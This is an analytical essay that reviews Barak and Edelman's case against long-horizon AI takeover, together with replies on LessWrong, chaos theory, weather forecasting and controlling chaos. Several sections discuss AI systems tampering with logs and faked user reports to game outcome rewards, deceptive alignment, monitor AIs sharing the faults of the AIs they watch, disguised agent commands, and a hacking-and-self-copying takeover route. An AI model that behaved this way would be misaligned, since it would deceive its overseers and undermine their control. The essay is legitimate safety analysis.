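The obstacle is smaller when each step is less likely to fail. If the risk per step is 0.1% instead of 1%, a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time, so a system that is already fairly competent can learn from much longer tasks. It also helps if developers can score the same task after every 100 steps, because each stage then gives a usable signal. The claim is strongest for a beginner in an environment that nobody can reset or score until the end, and running a country is closer to this than writing software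 is.

In the comments, Barak estimated that training takes roughly one round of scoring and adjustment for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 100 billion rounds, so each round would have to be short.

The authors therefore expect powerful systems whose training rewards only short stretches of work. The standard example is next-token prediction, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. They don't expect experience on the job to change these systems much. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 5,000 tokens, or 2 million a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. The essay equates this with 5 million years of reading, but its own figures give 500,000, which is still more than enough to support the argument.

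Barak and Edelman argue that long-term goals won't reliably arise unless they help with the training objective or at least correlate with it. They imagine a programming AI that is rewarded whenever its code passes the tests for the current task. After release, it also writes the tests for its own future code. An AI that cared about its total reward might deliberately write one bad test now, accept a low score, and pass easily later. But the AI they describe was never rewarded in training for sacrificing one task for the next, so they see no reason for it to do this.

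The essay gives GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example. After about ten repetitions of "blah", the next word is very probably "blah" again. A model that chose its words to make its predictions as accurate as possible over a whole text could therefore write a few improbable "blah"s and then repeat the word forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because it was trained to predict each next word of text that people had written.

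Both examples support the claim that short-term training doesn't automatically produce long-term scheming, but they don't show that it can't. In a footnote, the authors concede that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals for subtle reasons. They expect avoiding this to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals.

### Two other routes to long-term goals

The most detailed reply in the LessWrong thread is almost certainly by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The reply's writer mentions four years of experimental work there. Edelman asks him whether his scenario is the one he described in an earlier post, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which paulfchristiano published.

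Christiano shares the essay's scepticism about an AI outwitting humanity at three-dimensional chess, and he agrees that AI will have its greatest advantage in well-defined short-term work. He also thinks that AI will probably not take over the world, but he puts the risk at roughly 10–20%, which he considers far too high. He isn't persuaded that Hypothesis 2 is doubtful. In his view, the essay considers only one way for it to be true, that developers deliberately train AIs to plan far ahead because such planning is useful. He describes two others, neither of which requires an AI to be better than humans at long-range planning.

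The first route starts with an ordinary business that wants an AI to write good code. The business could have people read the code and judge the AI's reasons for it, or it could run the code and reward good results, such as low running costs and happy users in the first hour. Rewarding results often works better, especially when the AI knows more than its reviewers. But it also rewards code that makes results look good by altering logs or faking user reports.

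If the company discovers some of this tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within weeks. In the second case, the AI has to think weeks ahead, though nobody wanted it to. If the company later catches subtler tampering and trains against that too, the AI's planning horizon can lengthen again. Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this sort if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

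The same thing can happen through selection. Suppose 95 of 100 AIs care only about today's score and the other five have long-term goals. The 95 tamper whenever that would raise today's score, while the five hold back because getting caught would ruin their plans. If each inspection removes half of the remaining short-term AIs and none of the others, about three of the 95 are left after five inspections, and the five are in the majority. Christiano gives the starting proportions, but the removal rate is invented for illustration.

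Edelman objected that businesses would have to ignore a danger they had already been warned about. He also thought the AIs would have to be almost infallible at hiding their tampering, since some of the damage would reach users and alarm everyone. Christiano replied that companies would notice tampering that hurt them. He worried that the easiest fix would be to train the AIs further against the examples the companies had caught, which would lengthen the AIs' time horizon.

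Another commenter compared the situation to climate change, where decades of clear evidence have not led to an adequate response. Edelman answered that when people burn fossil fuels, nearly all the harm falls on others. He compared a company with an untrustworthy AI to one with a dishonest employee or bad accounts, problems that companies spend a good deal to avoid. He admitted that the climate comparison would be convincing if nearly all the harm from misbehaving AI fell on outsiders. Who is harmed probably depends on the type of failure. A company will notice faked sales figures much sooner than an AI that does its job well while waiting for a chance to do something else.

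Christiano's second route, usually called deceptive alignment, concerns that kind of AI. Suppose an AI acquires a long-term goal during training and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. It then has a reason to score well so that it keeps the goal. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, so many such goals lead to excellent behaviour in training. Very few short-term goals do, apart from the goal of scoring well. Training that selects only on behaviour can't distinguish the two kinds of goal, so it might produce either. Christiano called this speculative but plausible and gave it a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resisted simple fixes.

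Edelman also found it plausible but doubted that anyone could predict such details of training without closer examples. He gave two reasons to expect short-term goals instead. First, if the part of a system that holds its goal is separate from the part that pursues it, developers might be able to penalise long-term goals directly. Second, he expected an AI whose only goal is a good score to score better than a schemer, because it can improve throughout training, while a schemer must work out each time that behaving well serves its plan.

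He also argued that for Hypothesis 2 to be true in this way, deceptive alignment would have to happen practically every time. If even some powerful systems were honest, humans would have powerful help. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but noted that people might be unable to tell which systems were honest. This is a serious difficulty for the essay's picture of humans aided by AI, because people can't simply rely on the honest systems if they don't know which ones they are.

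### An AI that keeps its plans short

The essay argues that nobody, human or machine, gains much from elaborate plans over many years. One LessWrong commenter, trying to reconstruct what Yudkowsky would say, replied that if so, a superintelligence would know this too and would make short, simple plans in areas where it did have an advantage. For example, it could use its engineering skill to break into computer networks and infect as many machines as possible with a version of itself adapted to run across them.

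The reply uses the essay's own concessions. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans at hacking, which they list as a skill of engineers rather than leaders. By their definition, taking over the world requires long-range planning. But an attacker might take over through a series of steps that each take days, choosing each step after seeing how the last one turned out. Christiano made a similar point about planning in general. He thinks most of what looks like three-dimensional chess is short-term reasoning applied to questions about the distant future.

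Barak answered that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would be one more deceptive, power-seeking actor in a world that already has many. Edelman asked why such an AI would be more likely to take over than a group of humans with the same ambition and short-term AI to help them. He suggested that the methods people use against each other, such as alliances and the threat of retaliation, could also stop an AI that wasn't much more capable than its opponents.

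An AI has some advantages over an ambitious human group, such as being able to copy itself. Threats of retaliation may also work less well against an AI because it has no capital city to bomb. But human groups start with money, legal rights and allies, and would use the same AI tools to attack and defend. So the short-plan reply shows that an AI could be dangerous without being a master strategist, but not that it would win. That would depend on how good the defenders' own AI was and whether they could rely on it.

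### Could the defenders trust their own AI?

Barak and Edelman are optimistic about defence. They distinguish between preventing harm, deterring it and raising people not to want to cause it. They complain that AI safety research has mostly worked on the machine equivalent of the third, and would put more effort into prevention. For example, short-term AI could help people write software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks can't succeed. Such software would also protect against human criminals, so it would be useful whatever goals AI turns out to have.

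Kosoy questioned whether people could give their tools the right instructions. Even if every important step in a cyberwar were a short-term task, someone would still have to define "to hack" or "to prevent from hacking" precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Barak replied that hacking is fairly well defined, because people catalogue and score security flaws, and anyone can verify a working attack by running it. This is a good answer for attack, but defence is harder to score because a system that has survived every known attack may fail against the next one.

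Another commenter supposed that the humans and the hostile AI each had a copy of ChatGPT. Users already found that it didn't reliably do what they wanted, which made it less useful even though the failures were harmless. In chess terms, ChatGPT is like an extra queen that sometimes doesn't move when told to.

Christiano's version is more alarming. If AI becomes much better than people at short-term work, humans will need AI to catch misbehaving AI, and the monitoring AI may have the same faults as the AI it monitors. Edelman asked whether this assumed that the monitoring AI had long-term goals, and Christiano said yes. The argument therefore depends on one of his two routes, but if either is common, giving humans more AI help might strengthen the misbehaving AI instead.

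Barak proposed dividing work among AIs with separate training and objectives. In a software company, one AI would suggest a feature and name a simple measure it should improve, such as page load time. A second would write the code, and a third would look for bugs in it. Humans could tell whether pages loaded faster even if they couldn't understand the code. Nobody would approve a feature because of a long story about how the company and its competitors would respond to each other.

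Christiano liked the idea but compared the humans in it to laypeople overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, if those engineers cared only about looking good today. The engineers would argue about each other's proposals and tests, and the laypeople would have to decide who was right. He thought real companies manage this by learning over years which experts to trust. He was fairly optimistic that the arrangement could work beyond human level, but thought it unclear how far. He could accept a 75% chance that the problem never becomes serious, but thought a claim of 99% was hard to defend. Barak declined to give a number, saying he didn't know what the difference between 75% and 90% would mean for such events.

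### The essay four years later

The essay's description of AI research quickly became outdated. In 2022 it said that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. The method has since become a central part of how companies train their leading models, including reasoning models such as o1 and R1, which solve problems in mathematics and programming. Success in these subjects is consistent with the essay's argument about dead ends, because a computer can check the answer and start again. The models also begin with what they learned from predicting text, so they succeed often enough to learn from the rewards.

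This training often rewards results, the starting point of Christiano's first route. In a talk from early 2024, recalled in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the speaker estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from large amounts of such training on long tasks that affect the world, but only 5–10% from scaling up text prediction alone. These are one person's judgements, but they place the greater danger in training on long tasks, which the essay predicted would be impractical.

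In 2022, a commenter asked Barak whether he was predicting that AIs in 2026 would be unable to pursue goals for long periods mostly on their own, and offered to bet. Barak answered that such an AI would consist of pieces that each made progress people could understand. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which would get from New York to Los Angeles through many short trips. Its makers wouldn't train it by repeatedly sending it on the whole drive and rewarding it only when it arrived. The commenter expected developers to add at least a little training on whole tasks, which they have since done.

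Barak's prediction about understandable steps has held up better. Investigators could reconstruct most of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 from the agents' own messages and commands, though the agents had disguised some of the commands. Another comment from 2022 had warned that developers who punish visible bad steps while still rewarding success may teach a system to hide its scheme. Nobody has shown that such training is why the agents disguised their commands.

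METR measures an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about three and a half minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. The latest measurement METR treats as usable is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

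At 2,000 working hours a year, a three-year strategy takes 6,000 hours, which is 375 times 16 hours, or between eight and nine doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to three years of work in a little under three years. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long.

The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because METR can score its tasks as soon as the model finishes them. In Barak and Edelman's terms, even a 6,000-hour task of this kind would be work for a short-term AI. A long horizon on such tasks means that an AI can complete a large engineering project, not that it can choose a strategy for a company whose competitors respond. No one has a way to test that in less than several years. The measurements therefore don't resolve the essay's doubt about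 AI CEOs, but they suggest that its "sweet spot" of a "not-too-long horizon" is growing fast. An AI that can work alone for weeks at hacking or engineering could do a great deal of damage before it needed a long-term strategy.

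## Does chaos limit what any planner can foresee?

Barak and Edelman's case against long, intricate plans relies on the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to foresee it far ahead. In mathematics, a system is chaotic if small errors about its starting state grow exponentially with time. Such a system can follow exact rules with no randomness, but a forecaster who knows those rules perfectly will still go wrong if his measurement of the starting state is slightly off. Chess players don't have this problem because they know exactly where every piece stands.

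### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly

error = δ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error at which the forecast is still useful, so that beyond it the forecaster would do as well by quoting the historical average. The forecast runs out at the time T when the error reaches Δ:

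δ × e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing both sides by δ, taking the natural logarithm (ln) and dividing by λ gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The prediction horizon, T, depends on λ, Δ and δ. The system determines λ, and the purpose of the forecast determines Δ, so a more intelligent forecaster can mainly reduce δ, for example by designing better instruments. But T grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Halving δ adds (ln 2)/λ to the horizon, which is the time an error takes to double. Each further gain of the same length requires another halving.

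| Starting error becomes smaller by a factor of | Days gained if errors double daily |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 |

If errors double daily, a forecaster who can see 10 days ahead would need measurements about a thousand times more accurate to see 20 days ahead, and about a million times more accurate to see 30.

The formula assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect, but in practice a slightly wrong model adds new errors at every step. It also assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. In a system like the atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest because small eddies change much faster than large weather systems, so each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter and so on (invented numbers), all possible halvings together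 would add only two days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report diminishing returns of this kind in two physics-based models of the atmosphere, in which the tiniest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Physicists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it would limit how far ahead forecasts could reach however good the measurements became.

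### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is a favourite example of chaos. The *Overture* chapter of the textbook ChaosBook uses it to introduce most of the book's ideas. Heninger (2023) applies it to superintelligence in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, published on the website of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

He simplifies the machine to three round disks of radius R, arranged in a triangle with gaps of at least L between them. The ball moves at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and bounces off the disks without losing energy. The aim is to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible. To see how errors grow, he follows two balls that travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, towards the same disk:

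1. Because the disk is curved, the balls hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different directions. If the angle between those directions is a, then a is at least d/R.
2. A ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so a difference of a in the surface turns into a difference of 2a in the balls' directions.
3. The balls then travel at least L to the next disk, by which time they are at least 2aL apart.

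Their separation has therefore grown from d to at least (2L/R)d. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies it by at least five, and after N bounces it is at least 5^N × d. An atom is about 10^−10 m wide. Starting from an error of that size, after 12 bounces the separation is

5^12 × 10^−10 m ≈ 0.024 m

or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

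The horizon formula applies here with bounces in place of time. Taking 2 cm as the largest useful error and ln 5 as the growth rate per bounce gives these limits:

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 0.00001 mm | 9.0 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom's width) | 11.9 |

Improving the launcher's precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, would make the ball's path predictable for between eight and nine more bounces.

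Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however good its simulations and manufacturing, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. A superintelligence might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, by designing sharper cameras or a better-machined board, but it would still be limited to 12. He argues that the ball's position cannot, even in principle, be known more precisely than an atom's width, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes velocity less certain as position becomes more precise. This seems too strong, because the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit near 6 × 10^−18 m, which would allow about 22 bounces. An atom's width is better understood as a practical limit, since the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of jiggling atoms.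 Correcting this barely weakens the argument, because a launcher more than ten million times as precise would add only about ten bounces.

### What stays predictable

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos puts a low ceiling on performance at some tasks, even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. They are replying to an idea the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future if it knew the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant. They answer that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give approximate knowledge of the future. Forecasting such a system is too hard for a superintelligence to do much better than people, just as tic-tac-toe is too easy.

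Critics who cite chaos allow that some prediction is still possible. In relatively simple chaotic systems, a forecaster can often predict the statistics of the motion without being able to predict the motion itself. For example, nobody can predict which disk the ball will hit on its twentieth bounce, but someone who has watched a thousand launches can estimate how many balls will still be between the disks after five bounces. A superintelligence might be better than people at finding such regularities.

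Even the statistics can be unpredictable if the chaos is non-stationary, meaning that the statistics change unpredictably over time, or multistable, meaning that the system can settle into quite different kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. Some patterns can survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies, but they are hard to find.

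Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, depending on the circumstances. Nobody knows whether chaos in the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into differences in what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always predict how someone would respond to what it showed or told them. It would especially struggle to control a person precisely over a long period.

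That inference is reasonable for a scheme that needs one named person to do one particular thing months later. Most manipulation requires less foresight. A fraudster who writes to 10,000 people needs only a few of them to answer and doesn't care which, so he can rely on the average response rate. In a conversation, a manipulator can also adjust to each reply, so he never has to forecast more than a sentence or two ahead.

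### Two weeks of weather

People have put more effort into predicting the weather than any other chaotic system. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are good for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place. Meteorologists often estimate that forecasts have gained about one day of range per decade. Heninger and Johnson note that this improvement looks linear, although the computing power behind it has grown exponentially. They guess that the growth in computing power has roughly kept pace with a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day. The horizon formula also implies that if forecasters halve the starting error every decade, they gain the same number of days every decade.

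The point where the improvement must stop is less clear. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The figure was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. Later studies changed it only modestly. One from 2019 estimated that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In experiments that ran a detailed model twice from almost identical states, the difference between the two runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

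Vonich and Hakim tested the limit in a new way, by asking how long a forecast could stay accurate if it began from the best possible starting state. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. For the true weather they used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their method worked as follows:

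1. Take a past date and run GraphCast from the ERA5 starting state.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather then did.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would have changed the forecast's error.
4. Change the starting state so as to reduce the error, and run the forecast again.

They repeated this many times for each date, starting with a two-day forecast and lengthening it by three days at a time. GraphCast itself stayed the same.

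They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. After ten days, the forecasts from the adjusted starting states had on average 86% less error than the originals (measured as a weighted average of squared errors), and the worst case improved by 77%. They extended the forecasts for 61 of the dates to 32 days. Those forecasts of pressure patterns remained useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were typically no larger than the errors meteorologists already expect in a starting state.

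The method can't forecast next month's weather, because its second step needs that weather as an input. It is like filming a pinball shot, then adjusting a simulated launch until the simulated ball follows the same path. A real forecaster would have to pick the right starting state in advance, which Vonich and Hakim say they can't yet do.

It is also unclear whether the adjustments brought the starting state closer to the true atmosphere or compensated for faults in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. On the fourth day, when the adjustments helped Pangu-Weather most, its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this gap may exist because Pangu-Weather can take in only part of the adjusted information, but much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

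A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting state alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast's internal parameters, again fitting each forecast to the known outcome. This reduced the ten-day error by about as much as changing the starting state had, so the reduction alone couldn't show which correction was right. When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to the starting state only if they also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the benefit to GraphCast from changing the starting state alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. A further version, which adjusted the model separately for each day, fitted the record even better but was also more likely to overfit. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows the atmosphere is predictable for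 longer than people had thought.

Another reason for caution is that the models seem to lack the real butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. In the version with a 24-hour step, small errors grow slowly and forecasts stay skilful for 9.3 days. In the version with a one-hour step, small errors grow rapidly, much as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts stay skilful for only two days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four other machine-learning models, all probabilistic, also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. A 30-day forecast inside GraphCast may therefore be possible partly because small errors grow more slowly there than in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale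 errors affect large-scale weather less than the standard theory holds, in which case the models lose little by ignoring them.

I don't think this research gives much support to the view that a superintelligence could forecast far ahead despite chaos. The two-week figure may well be too low, and a better forecaster might extend useful forecasts by a week or two. But even on the most optimistic reading, forecasts stop being useful after about a month.

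### Keeping the ball on the flippers

A limit on forecasting counts against the chess-engine analogy only if a planner who can't predict also can't win. Heninger argues that a pinball player who doesn't know what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He considers the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others, and replies that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers, the two levers at the bottom, and carefully send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. In a footnote, he calls the resulting game pretty boring and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls after a few uses to bring back some chaos.

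Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, replied that this description refutes the essay's main claim. He argued that Heninger had proved something about predicting a ball that nobody touches, then drawn a conclusion about skill at playing. Gwern pointed out that the conclusion would have been the same if the calculation had given 120 or 1,200 bounces instead of 12, so it can't have depended on the number. By his account, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and they stop mainly because of fatigue. He also listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as using magnets or opening the back of the machine.

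Gwern is right that the conclusion about skill doesn't follow. He and Heninger agree on most of the facts, though, since Heninger says that players improve by working where the board is predictable. Heninger's argument still supports a narrower claim, that intelligence brings little extra benefit to a player who has to send the ball between the disks. The question for a conflict with an AI is then whether the AI could stay out of the unpredictable parts of the world.

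A pinball machine does little to prevent this, but human opponents might try to. If people suspected that an AI's plan relied on a company's routines, they could change the routines at random, though they rely on those routines too. In the odds games against Stockfish, the weaker player, titotal, wanted quiet positions because complicated ones gave the engine more chances to set traps. So a weaker side can't assume that disorder will help it.

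### Steering without a long forecast

Besides avoiding chaos, a planner can use feedback control, which means steering by repeated observation and correction without forecasting the whole path. A person balancing a broomstick on one hand can't predict how it will sway over the next minute, but he can watch which way it tips and move his hand to catch it. Yudkowsky's friend who drives to the airport similarly adjusts when he meets an unexpected traffic jam.

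Suppose that a machine could nudge the pinball after every bounce, and that it could measure and correct the ball's path to within 0.1 mm. By the next disk, the error would have grown to about 0.5 mm. The machine would then bring it back to 0.1 mm, and so on, so after 12 bounces or 12,000 the error would still be only about 0.5 mm. Without the nudges, the same machine would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. (The sums use Heninger's minimum growth of five times per bounce, and a somewhat larger factor wouldn't change the result.)

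In general, if each correction leaves an error ε and the next one comes after a time τ, the error in between never exceeds ε × e^(λτ). It stays below the tolerable limit Δ as long as

τ < (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The right-hand side is the horizon formula again. It gives how far ahead a forecaster can predict, but for a controller it is only the longest safe wait between observations.

Gwern argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if uncontrolled, but fairly simple, very fast control systems hold it in place. The same substitution helps an AI that can observe and act much faster than its opponents, but only with processes it can both observe and influence.

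Chaos can even reduce the force a controller needs. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to make a chaotic system behave regularly with only small nudges. Their method relies on the infinitely many periodic orbits that a chaotic system typically has within its irregular motion. These are paths that would repeat forever if the system followed one exactly. But they are unstable, like a broomstick standing on its end, so the system wanders close to one, follows it briefly and drifts away.

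The controller chooses an orbit that gives good performance and waits until the system happens to come near it. Let x be the system's distance from the orbit on one pass, in the direction in which it tends to drift away. If the distance would grow by a factor g before the next pass, and a nudge can shift the result by u, the distance on the next pass is

g × x + u

Choosing u = −g × x makes this zero. The nudge can be small because x is small. The system moves towards the orbit by itself in the remaining directions. If the strongest available nudge is u_max, the method works only when x is smaller than about u_max/g, so the controller has to wait until x is that small.

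Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a pair of simple equations that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. The average wait grew as they reduced the largest permitted nudge, roughly as their theory predicted. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the orbit most of the time but occasionally broke away, wandered chaotically and had to be brought back under control. With too much noise, the method fails. The method doesn't require the system's equations, because a controller can work out the orbits and the right nudges from a long record of measurements. Later in 1990, another group used it to control a physical system and switched it between two orbits at will.

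The paper treats chaos as a possible advantage. Small nudges to a repeating system produce only small changes, but a chaotic system contains many different orbits, and the same nudges can hold it on whichever one the controller prefers. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used a chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes to steer it quickly to a chosen state, even despite noise. The review *Controlling chaos*, in *Physics Today*, concludes that people can often control chaos when they can't avoid it.

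These results refute the general claim that nobody can control what they can't predict, but they are weaker evidence that an AI could steer a society. The controller in these experiments can hold the system only on orbits that already exist. It also needs a long record of the system returning to nearly the same states, and history rarely repeats itself that closely. Nobody in the experiments opposes the controller, whereas a hostile AI would face people making corrections of their own. To do that, they would only need to notice that things were going badly, not work out the AI's whole plan.

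By adjusting to feedback, an AI that keeps its plans short could still make progress toward its goals in a chaotic world. But this also isn't "3-dimensional chess", and people with short-term AI could steer in the same way.

### Growth that doesn't settle down

Kosoy raised a different objection to the argument from chaos, that Barak and Edelman had misapplied the theory. In her view, its central observation concerns systems with a limited range of possible states (a compact phase space). In many such systems, any initial uncertainty eventually spreads into one fixed pattern of probabilities, called the stationary distribution. Similarly, a drop of ink stirred into a tank ends up spread evenly, wherever it went in. By then, knowing the starting position doesn't help predict the current state, so a plan that depended on it is worthless.

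Kosoy argued that wealth and technology, unlike the ink, haven't settled into a fixed distribution. Economic output and technical progress have trended upward for a long time, and humanity is still far from whatever physical limit they must have. A planner who gains an early lead in them might keep it, so an AI could have plenty of room to plan further ahead than people can.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose one side's wealth grows three percentage points a year faster than its rival's, while random shocks typically change the ratio between them by about 15% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the advantage adds up to about 3t after t years, while the shocks partly cancel out and add up to only about 15√t. After one year the figures are 3 and 15, so luck mostly decides who has gained. After 25 years both are 75. After 100 years the advantage is 300 and the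 shocks are 150, so the faster-growing side is very probably ahead. Unlike the weather, the winner in this example becomes easier to predict further into the future.

Barak replied that one can split the future into a predictable component, which may keep growing, and a chaotic one, which amounts to noise over the long run. A fairly simple rule captures the predictable component about as well as anything can. Complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, he said, so simple ones account for most of the accuracy anyone can achieve at long range. On this view, an AI planner would have little advantage over people in the calculation above, since anyone can follow the advice to "grow faster than your rival".

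He pointed to theorems in the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics about rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. With 101 inputs, for example, the majority rule answers yes if more than half of the inputs are yes, and the parity rule answers yes if the number of yeses is odd. If each input has a 5% chance of being recorded wrongly, the majority rule still gives the right answer about 86% of the time. The parity rule does no better than a coin toss, because each wrong input reverses its answer and there are usually several.

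The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The parity rule takes one sentence to state, but it is fragile because its answer depends on every input. Other rules can be very hard to discover without being fragile in that way. Yudkowsky's air conditioner would have baffled a thirteenth-century engineer, yet it keeps working despite dust and changing weather. Barak's theorems don't exclude the possibility that a superintelligence might similarly find strategies that nobody else would think of and that still work when many details go wrong.

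Weather models offer some support for the idea that leaving out chaotic detail can improve long-range forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given every variable at the finest time step. But a neural network trained on slow variables is still a complicated rule, and finding out which variables to ignore may take intelligence.

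Kosoy found Barak's claim suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She answered that the world contains processes on many timescales, and the state a fast process settles into acts as a control on slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slowest processes, decide where they should go, and work backwards to what has to happen this year and this week. Someone who builds a port can plan for decades of trade without forecasting the waves. To make the dispute more precise, Barak then proposed calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of measures that people can check in the short term explains why it is good. Kosoy partly agreed but thought a rigorous version would need algorithmic information theory, which measures how short a description of something can be.

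Neither Kosoy nor Barak established as much as they needed to. Kosoy showed that chaos in a bounded system is a poor model of an economy, but a trend that continues isn't necessarily one that a clever planner can change. If output grows at much the same rate whoever is in charge, extending the trend line is enough to forecast it, as Barak would expect. Heninger and Johnson also complicate her point, because they list the failure to settle into fixed statistics as something that can make a chaotic system even harder to predict. She would still need to identify slow processes that an agent could shift now with lasting effects, and show that finding the right shift takes more intelligence than people and their short-term AI have.

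Barak would need to show that the best long-range strategies are simple enough for people to find and check. A theorem about noise isn't enough, because it applies to the economy or to politics only if their noise is like the noise in the theorem. Records comparing elaborate forecasts of human affairs with simple ones would be better evidence, though even these come from human forecasters. He would also have to address strategies that are hard to discover but robust once found, since an AI could use those in a chaotic world without seeing far ahead.

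## Does greater intelligence bring better long-range strategy?

If long-range strategy depended mainly on quick thinking, the people who run large companies and countries should be among the quickest thinkers. Barak and Edelman looked for evidence of this in Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations, using figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that compared men in various "elite" occupations.

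| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
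| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large firm did better than about 80% of men, and the average doctor better than about 88%.

Barak and Edelman accept that intelligence is more than a test score. But they expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill they think intelligence tests roughly measure in humans. If this skill were the key to leading a company or a country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. In fact, leaders score lower than the professionals in the table and earn more. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman call it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much companies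 pay their current ones.

However, average scores in the table rise with the size of the firm, and members of parliament outscore mayors. So among people who make long-range decisions, those with the most at stake tend to score highest. Doctors may also score well partly because medical schools choose students by their marks, which would make their scores weaker evidence of what the work demands.

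### What a partial effect would look like

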